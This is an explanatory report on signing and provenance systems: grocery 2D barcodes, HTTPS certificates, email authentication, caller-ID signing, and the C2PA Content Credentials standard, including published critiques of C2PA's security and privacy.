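Most early adopters avoid the problem of two sides waiting for each other because they put the code on products they control. Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, uses square codes on fresh food that hold the batch, best-before date, weight and price. GS1 (2022), which promotes the codes, says they can cut food waste by up to 40% on products that have fully switched, but that figure is the best result on selected products. *The Movement towards Sustainable & Circular Supply Chains* (Snioch and Ang, 2025) reports that Żabka, a Polish convenience chain, has introduced square codes with the fresh-food brand Nowalijka across more than 11,000 stores.

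Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, can scan QR codes at every till. Yet GS1 UK's *Every second counts* reports that it had only three products with no striped barcode in early 2026. In April it switched its own-label core sausage range to QR codes, and GS1 UK's *Tesco becomes the first UK supermarket to transition an entire product range* reports that no British supermarket had switched a whole range before. So a chain may be able to scan QR codes at every till and still sell very few products that rely on them.

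Tesco's two years of trials show why it is moving slowly. With a million scans of fresh produce a day, a QR code that takes half a second longer to read costs:

1,000,000 × 0.5 seconds × 365 days ≈ 50,000 hours a year

A two-second delay would add up to 200,000 hours, worth more than £2 million at the minimum wage. Striped barcodes usually come printed with the rest of the packaging, but manufacturers have to print a QR code containing the expiry date on the production line, because the date changes daily. Milk lines fill 200 bottles a minute, so if staff test the print every 30 minutes, a faulty printer could mark 6,000 bottles before anybody notices. Shiny wrappers reflect the scanner's light, and bread is already in its soft bag when the bakery adds the date.

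The data must also be right. The date goes into the code as year, month and day, so February 5, 2027 is 270205. If a supplier writes it as day, month and year, 050227, the till will read it as February 27, 2005, and may block the sale of the food as expired.

Branded goods are following in small numbers. Lake reports in *2D Barcodes Move From Retail Pilot To European Reality* that Carrefour has put the codes on 50 of its own products, while the German drugstore chain dm is testing them with the manufacturer Beiersdorf on a line of deodorants. Deodorant does not spoil in a week, so the brand has less use for an expiry date at the till. Beiersdorf's manager in Germany spoke of reaching customers who scan the code with their phones. Phones can already do that without any change to the shop's tills, so a brand with that aim has little reason to press shops to upgrade. A GS1 representative told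 Lake that the ambition was to complete the change across the industry by 2030 at the latest.

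## Signed identities for websites, email and phone calls, 2010 to 2026

Shops know their suppliers, so they can accept product numbers that anyone could copy. But people who open a web page, read an email or answer the phone often cannot tell who is at the other end, and criminals profit by posing as a bank or an employer. Since about 2010, engineers and regulators have pushed for signatures or published records that let the receiving side check a web address, an email address or a phone number. Today almost all page loads in the Chrome browser use a signed certificate, but fewer than half of American phone calls arrive with a signature.

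### What a signature and a certificate prove

A valid signature shows that a message has not changed since it was signed and that the signer held a particular private key, but not who the signer is. A forger can generate a key pair in a second, label the public key "Bank of America" and sign messages that pass the check.

A certificate is a small file that links a public key to a name. A certificate authority signs it after checking the link. Browsers come with a list of the authorities whose signatures they accept, much like C2PA's trust list for media files.

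When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends its certificate. The browser checks that the certificate contains the address the user asked for, that it has not expired, and that its signature traces back to an authority the browser trusts. The server then uses its private key to sign data from that connection, which prevents an impostor from passing as the bank by sending a copy of its public certificate. The browser and server also agree on a secret key and encrypt everything that follows. Web addresses that begin with "https://" use this procedure, while those that begin with "http://" have neither the check nor the encryption.

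The value of the name depends on what the authority checked. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues) describes three levels. For domain validation, the authority confirms only that the applicant controls the web address. For organisation validation, it also looks up the applicant's business registration, and for extended validation it makes more intensive checks. A criminal who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address controls that address, so they can get a domain-validated certificate for it without deceiving the authority.

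### Free certificates

Browsers had supported HTTPS since the 1990s, yet 55% to 70% of page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. The five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one address. Installing it often took an administrator more than an hour and had to be repeated every year or so. About 20% of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them. A small site that took no payments had little reason to go to this trouble.

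Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that grew out of projects at Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's server requests, installs and renews them automatically. They last only 90 days, which gives site owners a strong reason to automate. Automation kept the service cheap to run. The organisation behind it spent about $3 million in 2018, and by January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names.

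Browsers accepted Let's Encrypt certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an authority they already trusted, had agreed in 2014 to vouch for Let's Encrypt's key. Browser and platform makers took until August 2018 to add that key to all the major lists of trusted authorities, but website owners could adopt the certificates without waiting for this.

DANE, a rival scheme published in 2012, let site owners put their keys in the internet's directory of domain names. It was also free, but browser makers first had to add support for reading the keys. They had no reason to do so while no sites used DANE, and sites had no reason to use it while no browser supported it. In 2019 no major browser supported DANE and almost no servers used it.

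Hosting companies, which run websites for other people, set up many of the certificates. By 2019, about 200 of them had built Let's Encrypt into their services, so their customers often got encryption without doing anything. One hosting group accounted for nearly 34 million addresses, or 27% of the publicly reachable addresses with Let's Encrypt certificates.

### Browsers begin to warn

Google began to favour encrypted sites in its search results in summer 2014, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome will mark HTTP pages as "not secure"*. Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016) announced that Chrome would also label unencrypted pages "not secure". In January 2017 the label appeared on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. Google then extended it to those where people typed any data and to all unencrypted pages in private browsing, and in July 2018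 to every unencrypted page.

| Date | Encrypted share of page loads | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | Let's Encrypt opened in December |
| August 2016 | about 46% | Google announced the labels a month later |
| July 2018 | about 73% | Chrome labelled every unencrypted page |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Growth levelled off |

The first and last rows come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and their ranges cover different operating systems. The 2016 figure is from eWeek and the 2018 figure from Duo Security. The counting methods differ, so only the large changes between rows are meaningful.

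Duo Security also reports that more than half of the million most popular sites would have received the label in July 2018, even though most page loads were encrypted. A few very large sites receive most of the traffic, just as a few brands of soap and cereal made up much of a supermarket's volume in the 1970s. According to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*, 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default in July 2018, up from 37 less than two years earlier.

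It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the free certificates and how much from the warnings. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. In September 2015, 62,142 of them had no encryption. That number fell by 22% in the 17 months to February 2017, by 38% in the next 11 months and by 32% in the 12 months after that. The faster fall began about when Chrome introduced its first labels, which suggests that the labels had an effect, but hosting companies were also adopting free certificates in those years.

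Let's Encrypt cannot account for all the change either. By January 2019 the number of sites without encryption had fallen by 41,780, but only 30,229 sites used Let's Encrypt. Even if all of those sites were new to encryption, more than a quarter of the fall came from sites that used other certificate authorities.

Browsers could strengthen their warnings about unencrypted sites once few such sites remained. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that a warning label was the most Chrome could do without disrupting browsing while unencrypted pages were common. Users often overlooked the label, and it appeared only after their data had crossed the network. Since October 2026 Chrome has instead asked users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. In an earlier trial, the median user saw fewer than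 one such warning a week. In 2015 the same policy would have interrupted people so often that many would probably have turned it off.

Most of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Thousands of networks use the same private address, 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner whose control an authority could confirm. Excluding private addresses, nearly 97% of page loads on Linux were encrypted in 2025, as were 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

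Browser makers also have power over the certificate authorities. On December 3, 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop accepting one type of key used by the authorities from March 15, 2027, as part of a faster move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. Sites that depend on those keys will need new certificates, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. Google gave the sites just over three months, far less than FDA gave pharmacies. Sites can meet such a short deadline partly because they can now replace a certificate in minutes.

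### The company name in the address bar

Certificate authorities also sold extended validation certificates, which cost more and took days or weeks to issue. For sites that had one, browsers displayed the company's legal name beside the web address. The certificates were meant to confirm to users which organisation controls a site, and CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) retain that purpose. PKI Consortium (2019), a trade group for the certificate industry, argued that the certificates protected people from impostors. It pointed out that Bank of America's certificate gave the company's registration number and business location, so a harmed customer would know whom to pursue.

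But two companies can have the same legal name. Willison's *Extended Validation is Broken* recounts how a researcher, Ian Carroll, spent $100 to incorporate a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", like the well-known payments company, and $77 on an extended validation certificate for it. At the time, Apple's Safari browser hid the web address and showed only the company name, so Carroll's page would have looked genuine at any address. The certificate checks had worked as designed, because Carroll's company did exist. The issuer, Comodo CA, revoked the certificate in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*.

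Google tested whether users paid attention to the name at all. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid it from a random 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of people in each group. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, then compared how the two groups behaved on sites with extended validation:

| Behaviour on these sites | Name shown | Name hidden |
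|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Chrome's offers to fill in a card number that users accepted | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Visits that ended when the user closed the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits in which the user opened the security panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Users who saw the name opened the panel more often but seldom did anything there, perhaps because the long name attracted accidental clicks. On one of the 20 most visited sites, people made about 14 visits each when the name was missing, compared with 19 when it was shown. That comparison did not adjust for how much each group browsed overall.

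The researchers also surveyed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain, showing them a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some versions had the wrong country code beside the company's name, such as Russia's or Brazil's. The wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and no more than 8% of any group noticed anything odd about the code.

These results do not cover every kind of attack, because the experiment removed the name from genuine sites, which resembles a fake that matches the original in every other way. A user at an obviously wrong address might still notice a missing name and look more closely. Google also had a stake in the question as the maker of Chrome, although studies of older browsers in the 2000s had reached similar conclusions.

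In 2019 Chrome moved the name to the panel behind the padlock. Mozilla prepared the same change for Firefox and noted that Safari and Microsoft's Edge had already stopped showing the name. Visitors now had to open the panel to tell a site with extended validation from one with a free certificate.

Even the padlock misled people. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what it meant. Just 11% chose only the correct meaning, that the connection is secure, and 51% thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2018. The padlock can still make people feel safer, even though most sites, honest and dishonest, carry it. When the researchers removed it from a mock shop, the share of people who would go ahead with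 an order fell from 74% to 50%.

### Email senders and the mailbox companies

Email originally had no check on the sender, so anyone could write any address in the "From" line. Domain owners can now publish records in the internet's directory of domain names to help receiving servers check mail. A Sender Policy Framework (SPF) record lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain. A DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) record contains a public key, which the receiving server uses to check the signature that the sending server adds to each message.

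Neither check is enough to protect the "From" line. SPF examines a return address that readers normally don't see. A fraudster can put a bank's address in the "From" line and their own domain in the return address, and the message will still pass SPF. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) therefore requires at least one of the two checks to pass for the domain the reader sees. The domain's owner also publishes a request that receiving servers do nothing about messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

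SPF and DKIM date from the mid-2000s and DMARC from 2012, but many senders were slow to adopt them. In October 2023, Google said in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many bulk senders still did not secure their systems properly, which let attackers hide among them. A company that published the records mainly protected other people from forged mail. Mailbox companies could not reject all unauthenticated mail while so much of it was genuine.

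Google and Yahoo broke this deadlock by announcing the same requirements together. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them and make unsubscribing easy. Yahoo set no exact threshold. Its product manager Marcel Becker told senders, in remarks that Mailgun published, "If you send 4,999 messages, you still have to follow the requirements." According to a timeline from the security company Proofpoint, Google began rejecting some non-compliant mail in April 2024, and Microsoft began applying its own rules to Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses in May 2025. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says enforcement became stricter in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

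Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that published new authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024. More than half a million of them were among the top ten million domains, so over 5% of the top domains adopted or extended the checks in two months. Valimail sells authentication services, but it also cites Google's own figures, which show 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer in 2024. If both figures describe the same comparison, Gmail users received about 143 billion such messages in a year, compared with about 408 billion without the change.

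Senders could not avoid the requirements by choosing a different mailbox company, because recipients make that choice. A retailer whose customers use Gmail has to satisfy Google or lose the ability to email them. Publishing the records also costs little compared with using Walmart's radio tags, because a company does the work only once for each system that sends its mail.

However, a domain owner can satisfy Google's bulk-sender rule without asking anyone to block forgeries of its address, because Google accepts a DMARC record with a policy of taking no action on messages that fail the check. Authentication also does not stop spammers who register a domain and sign everything correctly, although it gives mailbox companies a reliable name to block.

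### Phone calls that lose their signatures

The number on a phone's screen is whatever the caller's equipment supplies. The American telecommunications regulator acknowledges that this has honest uses (FCC, 2026), such as a business showing its main number on calls from lines that only dial out. Scammers use the same freedom to show a local number or a bank's number.

The United States uses STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of standards for signing caller numbers. The caller's phone company signs a short record of the calling number, the number dialled and the time, and sends it with the request that sets up the call. The company that delivers the call checks the signature against a certificate. The record also includes a grade of A if the signing company knows the customer and that they have the right to use the number, B if it knows only the customer, or C if it only passed the call on from elsewhere,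 for example from abroad.

In 2019, Congress ordered the FCC to require the system, and large phone companies had to adopt it by June 30, 2021. The requirement applies to the parts of their networks that carry calls over the internet protocol (IP). Smaller companies got more time.

Almost five years after that deadline, most calls still arrived unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) reports that 42.7% of calls were signed when they reached the receiving company, and 27.8% had the best grade, A. The signed share had risen slightly from 41.7%, the sum of the three grades in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, while the share with an A had fallen from 30.1%. TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its data come from hundreds of phone companies that use its products (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026), so they may not represent the whole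 country.

The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. TNS (2026), which analyses calls for phone companies, found that 85% of traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. TNS (2024) reported the same 85% between the largest carriers for 2023, and 17% for calls from large carriers to smaller ones.

Older network links are the main reason calls lose their signatures. The signature travels inside an internet-style message, and older switched telephone networks have no place for it. When a call crosses one of these links, the voice and the number get through but the signature does not, and companies further along the route cannot restore it. Social platforms that strip provenance records from pictures cause a similar loss.

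One old link anywhere on the route is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the links between phone companies can carry signatures and that a call crosses three of them. The chance that its signature survives is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Calls between two large carriers probably cross fewer links, which would help explain why so many of them stay signed. A small company that starts signing its calls gains little if they leave through an old link. TransNexus finds that more companies are obtaining authority to sign even in months when the share of calls that arrive signed falls. It suspects that some of these companies send calls over old links to avoid being traced.

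Companies that deliver calls are in the same position as mailbox companies before 2024, but they cannot refuse unsigned calls as easily. In March 2026, a company that blocked unsigned calls would have turned away about 57% of all calls, including some from doctors, schools and relatives whose own phone companies had signed them correctly. Phone companies instead feed the signature into software that estimates whether a call is a scam, and investigators use it to trace illegal calls to their source. An honest caller therefore loses little when a signature disappears, and a small carrier has little commercial reason to replace an old link that drops signatures.

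Signatures that do arrive are also becoming less reliable. TNS (2026) reports falling confidence that calls with an A grade are legitimate, since scammers can get good grades through carriers with weak checks. The FCC has proposed rules to deal with some of these problems. Its April summary, *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), describes stricter standards for the grades, fewer loopholes, and a stronger duty on phone companies to know the companies that pass calls to them.

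## How Content Credentials work, 2019 to 2026

Content Credentials use the same kind of signatures and certificates as websites. A web server signs each new connection, but a credential has to stay with a picture while people crop it, repost it and keep it for years. C2PA's engineers therefore had to plan for edits, lost records and expired certificates as well as forgery.

### From two projects to one standard

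The standard grew out of two projects with different aims. The BBC and Microsoft's Project Origin dealt with news. Microsoft's researchers wanted to certify news reports so that nobody could alter them unnoticed between publisher and reader, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft staff. Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) set out to create an industry standard for crediting digital work to its makers. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a World Privacy Forum report, dates Project Origin to 2018 and the CAI to November 2019.

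In February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA, according to C2PA's *News*. It released version 1.0 of its specification in January 2022. If the two projects had continued separately, platforms might have had to read two formats, much as grocery manufacturers had feared that each chain would require a different symbol.

C2PA writes the specification, manages the trust list and decides which products conform. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) promotes the standard and helps people use it. According to the CAI's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, it publishes open-source software, opened an online course for developers in 2025 and has more than 6,000 members. Adobe pays for all of this work. C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" have live applications of Content Credentials. That number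 matches the CAI's membership, so it may include supporters who have no working product.

More than 300 organisations and individuals belonged to C2PA in September 2025, but only the steering committee, which then had 11 members, can approve a final specification. A seat on the committee costs $27,000. Sony joined in 2022, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon in 2024, and TikTok in July 2026. Like the grocery committee, it includes companies on both sides. Sony makes cameras and OpenAI makes AI generators, while Meta and TikTok run platforms where people see the results. Anyone may use the specification without joining or paying a licence fee, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. The bidders for the grocery symbol had likewise agreed to give up ownership of their designs.

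### One photograph, from camera to publisher

C2PA's specification gives the example of a photojournalist whose camera supports Content Credentials. When the photojournalist takes a picture, the camera creates a manifest, the signed bundle of statements, called assertions, that makes up one credential. In this example, the assertions give details of the camera and its GPS location, and include a thumbnail of the picture.

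Every manifest must contain two assertions, one of which lists actions such as "created", "edited" or "published". An action can include a field called the digital source type, which records how the content was made. Its value is "digitalCapture" for an ordinary digital photograph and "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for a picture that AI generated from scratch. AI generators use this field to label their output as AI-generated. The label's accuracy depends on the signer's honesty, because C2PA's system does not examine the picture for signs of AI.

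The other required assertion contains a hash, a short value that software calculates from the file, which ties the manifest to the picture. A UPC's check digit is similar, but it has only ten possible values, so about one random number in ten passes by chance. SHA-256, one of the hashes C2PA uses, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values (about 10⁷⁷), and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

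The camera then lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. If a forger changes one pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the manifest. If the forger replaces that hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim. If the forger then corrects the claim, the signature no longer matches, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

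Honest editing changes the hash too, so each program that edits the picture adds a manifest of its own. It names the version it started from as an "ingredient" and keeps that version's manifest. Suppose the photojournalist crops the picture, a photo editor at the newspaper brightens it, and the newspaper's publishing system prepares it for release:

| Stage | Who signs | What the new manifest records |
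|---|---|---|
| Taking the picture | The camera | Created by digital capture |
| Cropping | The photojournalist's program | Cropped; the camera's picture is the parent |
| Brightening | The photo editor's program | Brightened; the cropped picture is the parent |
| Release | The newspaper's system | Published; the brightened picture is the parent |

An ingredient can also be a component, such as one clip in a longer video, or an input, such as the prompt given to an AI generator.

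The published file contains four manifests, but only the last, which C2PA calls the active manifest, has a hash that a reader's software can compare with the picture. The camera's original is not in the file, so the software cannot check the camera's hash. The photojournalist's editing program checked that hash when it opened the original, and recorded the result in the manifest it signed. A reader who relies on the camera's record therefore also relies on the editing program having checked it properly.

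The history can also have gaps. If the photo editor uses a program that does not support the standard, the picture returns to the newspaper's system with an edit that no manifest describes. According to C2PA, the next program to sign the picture implicitly vouches for that edit. The small copy of the original can help because a reader can compare it with the published version.

### Checking who signed

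After verifying the hashes and the signature, the reader's software checks whether the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on the trust list. An intact, correctly signed manifest can still fail this check, because anyone can make their own certificate.

The certificate normally identifies a product or service, so a reader who checks it learns what kind of camera signed the picture but not who was holding it. C2PA removed personal and organisational identity from its core specification with version 2.0 in January 2024. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, began meeting a month later and wrote an extension for people who want to attach their names.

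Certificates expire, often long before people lose interest in the picture. The signing software can therefore ask a trusted time-stamping authority to confirm that the signature existed at a given time. If that time was before the certificate expired, verification software can accept the signature indefinitely. A camera without an internet connection cannot get a timestamp when it takes a picture, but C2PA allows another program to add one at any time before the certificate expires.

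### Who can get a certificate

C2PA first used an interim trust list, which it says it froze on January 1, 2026. Companies that want to join the new official list must go through a conformance programme, which C2PA introduced in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's later article *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices.

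The programme covers products that create credentials, products that check them, and the authorities that issue certificates. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes the procedure. A company signs a legal agreement with C2PA and supplies diagrams and documents explaining how its product works. A company whose product creates credentials must also explain how it stores its keys and resists abuse. Once C2PA accepts such a product, the company can buy certificates from an authority on the trust list. DigiCert (2025), which also issues website certificates, was one of the first authorities. Each authority sets its own prices.

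Each certificate also has one of two assurance levels, depending on how well the product protects its keys and the signing process. The maker of the camera or editing program applies for the certificate, so photographers do not need to.

This is a much higher barrier than Let's Encrypt's automatic check that an applicant controls a web address. C2PA's programme is supposed to establish that a product describes its own work accurately, which somebody can judge only by studying the product's design. However, Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of Scott Perry's talk about the programme, explains that applicants in the first phase would assert their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly.

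### When a platform re-encodes the picture

A social platform may shrink the newspaper's photograph to save space. The smaller copy looks the same to a viewer, but its data are different, so the hash no longer matches. Checking software will report that somebody has altered the picture if the platform keeps the old manifest, or find no manifest if the platform discards it. A platform that supports the standard can avoid both outcomes by adding a manifest that records the resizing and names the newspaper's version as the parent.

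Screenshots also lose the credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). People can delete them on purpose too, for example to hide that AI made a picture, and C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against this.

C2PA offers two ways to find a lost manifest if someone stored a copy online, whereas phone companies cannot restore a call's lost signature.

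One is an invisible watermark. Before publication, the newspaper's software makes tiny changes to the pixels that encode an identifying number, and stores the manifest in an online repository under that number. If the watermark survives the shrinking, a reader's software can extract the number and use it to retrieve the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark holds much less information than a manifest but can last long enough for software to find the manifest.

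The reader's software must also find the right repository. C2PA publishes a list of watermarking methods, which can include where to look up each method's numbers, but it does not run a central repository. In September 2025 its members were still testing prototypes of a decentralised way to find the right repository.

The other method is a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture's appearance. A hash changes completely when one pixel changes, but a fingerprint stays nearly the same when a platform shrinks the picture. The picture itself needs no preparation, but fingerprints produce false matches. If each unrelated picture has a one-in-ten-million chance of matching, a search of a repository of a billion pictures will return about 100 wrong ones. C2PA recommends that a person review manifests found this way.

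A manifest recovered through a watermark describes the original file, so the hash it contains does not match the smaller copy. The link between the copy and the manifest therefore depends on the watermark, and an attacker who managed to copy a genuine photograph's watermark into a different picture could lead checking software to the wrong manifest.

### Microsoft's study of the three methods

Young and colleagues studied how signed records, watermarks and fingerprints perform against such attacks. They conclude that software can confirm a picture's history with high confidence either by validating a manifest still attached to the file or by using a watermark to recover a valid manifest that a secure system created and signed. They do not think fingerprints can provide that confidence, and they warn that fingerprint searches become expensive on a large scale. Fingerprints remain useful to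 investigators who examine a few important pictures by hand.

Young and colleagues warn about "reversal" attacks, which make real media look fake or fake media look real. For example, somebody could use an AI editing program to change a few pixels of sky in a genuine photograph of police violence. The program would accurately record that AI had edited the picture, and a platform that displayed only an "AI" label would cast doubt on the whole scene. The researchers recommend showing where in a picture the edits occurred and, when possible, a small copy of each version that went into it.

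A public watermark detector creates another risk, because an attacker can submit slightly different copies of a picture until the detector stops finding the watermark, and so learn how to remove it. The study recommends extra protection, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

According to the study, an ordinary offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, because its owner has physical control of the device. The study recommends that manufacturers protect the signing process with secure enclaves, which are parts of a chip isolated from the rest of the device. It also recommends that platforms and public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. That would reduce false reassurance, but many genuine pictures would appear without any record, and Young and colleagues acknowledge that people might then wrongly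 doubt them.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in the study's preference for signed manifests. That also makes the study's account of the weaknesses more persuasive, because Microsoft gains little by exaggerating the faults of a standard it promotes.

### The April 2026 critique

C2PA intends Content Credentials to show where a file came from and reveal tampering, and describes them in its explainer as "not a cure-all for misinformation". In April 2026, researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the National Security Agency and the forensic firm Hacker Factor examined whether the design achieves those two aims.

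Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found only two security claims in the specifications. They added three properties that they consider essential for any system of this kind. Their analysis used formal methods, in which researchers describe a procedure mathematically and search for every way an attacker could defeat it, as well as tests of working products. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five properties:

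| Property | Does C2PA claim it? | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking tools detect changes to the credential | Yes | Some tools accept certificates after their issuer has cancelled them |
| Checking tools detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers | Yes | The same flaw |
| The signer and the checking tool agree on the time of signing | No | The researchers replaced a timestamp without detection |
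| Different checking tools reach the same result | No | Two approved tools disagreed about the same picture |
| Checking tools detect changes anywhere in the file | No | The researchers changed the location in a picture from a Google phone |

The first two failures have the widest consequences. When somebody steals or misuses a key, an authority can revoke its certificate, which means cancelling it early. But C2PA does not require checking tools to look for revocations, so a thief could keep signing forged pictures with the key after the revocation, and some approved tools would still accept them.

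PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the camera could combine several raw images, including one from a camera without Content Credentials, and sign the result. Adam Horshack used a Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature as valid. Another approved tool, Verifieddit, marked it invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

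C2PA tells the public that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptography. Horshack did not have to break any, because the camera itself signed the image. A secure enclave that only kept the key secret would not have prevented this. But to forge a credential, an attacker still needs a stolen key or a device that signs images it should refuse.

Replacing a timestamp is easier, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to it. An attacker can remove the timestamp and attach another. A photograph signed on the day of a riot could then appear to date from a month later.

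To protect privacy, C2PA lets a manifest's hash skip parts of the file, called the exclusion range, so that a photographer can later remove details such as GPS coordinates without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stored the location in that range, so the researchers could insert a false one, which an approved checking tool displayed without a warning.

Privacy also explains why C2PA made the revocation check optional. With the method C2PA permits, software asks the certificate authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal to the authority what somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer the software to download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but C2PA forbids this. They suggest additional signatures to address the weakness created by removing locations. If they are right, C2PA could fix both weaknesses without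 giving up privacy.

Some credentials stop working over time. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA's timestamps can prevent such failures, but they are optional.

Finally, Golaszewski and colleagues object that C2PA certifies products based largely on what their makers report, without examining source code or testing how the products behave. This matches the description of the certification programme's first phase in 2025. Their critique covers the programme's earliest version, 0.1. Young and colleagues say the programme now defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates. However, those levels apply to products that create credentials, and Golaszewski and colleagues found no security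 requirements for products that check them.

C2PA's list of announcements up to July 31, 2026 contains no reply to the critique. In September 2025, C2PA answered earlier criticism by defending certificates as a method with more than 30 years of history. It also said that signing software should record in the manifest whether its certificate was still good, but such a record cannot reveal a problem discovered later, as happened with Nikon. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro did adopt some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

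### Privacy and the risk of surveillance

A record that helps a newspaper prove where a photograph came from can also help a government find the photographer. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, has raised this concern within C2PA. In 2021 it described its work as co-chair of the task force on threats and harms, and welcomed a C2PA principle requiring members to review the specifications for possible abuse (WITNESS, 2021).

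In July 2026 WITNESS published a report with seven scenarios in which Content Credentials could expose people's identities, build profiles of their behaviour or help others watch them. WITNESS argues in *Trustworthy by Design* that technical standards are not enough without rules on how companies and governments may use the data. Under the specification, companies should let people choose whether to use Content Credentials, but Kaye and Dixon note that a company can build a product that overrides that choice.

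McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compared the WITNESS research with the Maryland critique and found that they support each other in places. A phone can use a different certificate for each photograph, so that nobody can link the pictures through the certificate. But the Maryland researchers found that the manifests still contain enough other details, such as the versions of editing tools and the order of edits, to link pictures from the same device.

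Checking a picture can also expose the person checking it. A website that asks users to upload a picture receives the whole file, its history, the user's internet address and the time of the check. The researchers found that the software contacted a server every minute even when the check ran on the user's own computer, so the server's operator could tell when an investigator was working and for how long.

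WITNESS worries that long histories could be used to profile someone over many years. McCollum points out that credentials which stop validating within a year would make such a profile less reliable, which weakens the privacy objection in one respect.

C2PA's main safeguards are that people need not use the system and that manifests need not identify anybody. According to C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, the assertions that C2PA controls have not been able to contain explicit personal information since version 2.0. Users can also redact a manifest by removing some of its assertions. In C2PA's example, a human rights organisation removes details about a photographer before publishing the picture. Kaye and Dixon note that redaction does not work for every kind of data, and that C2PA itself acknowledges in its study of possible harms that redacted information may sometimes remain accessible.

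Better cryptography could protect the signer further. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes methods ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer documenting human rights abuses wants to prove that she works for an agency such as Reuters. The agency wants to confirm this without being able to tell which photographer signed, so that no government can force it to reveal her name.

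These safeguards matter less if people come to distrust pictures without credentials. C2PA says it does not want to create a two-tier system, but its answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe." In the earlier example with 1,000 pictures, a photographer who stayed out to protect herself would become one of the few honest people without credentials as others adopted them, and strangers would be less likely to believe her pictures.

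## Who signs and what viewers see, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026, camera makers, phone makers and the largest AI companies were attaching Content Credentials to at least some of the files their products create. People who viewed those files on social media often saw no sign of the credentials, because the platforms had removed them or did not display their contents.

### Cameras and phones

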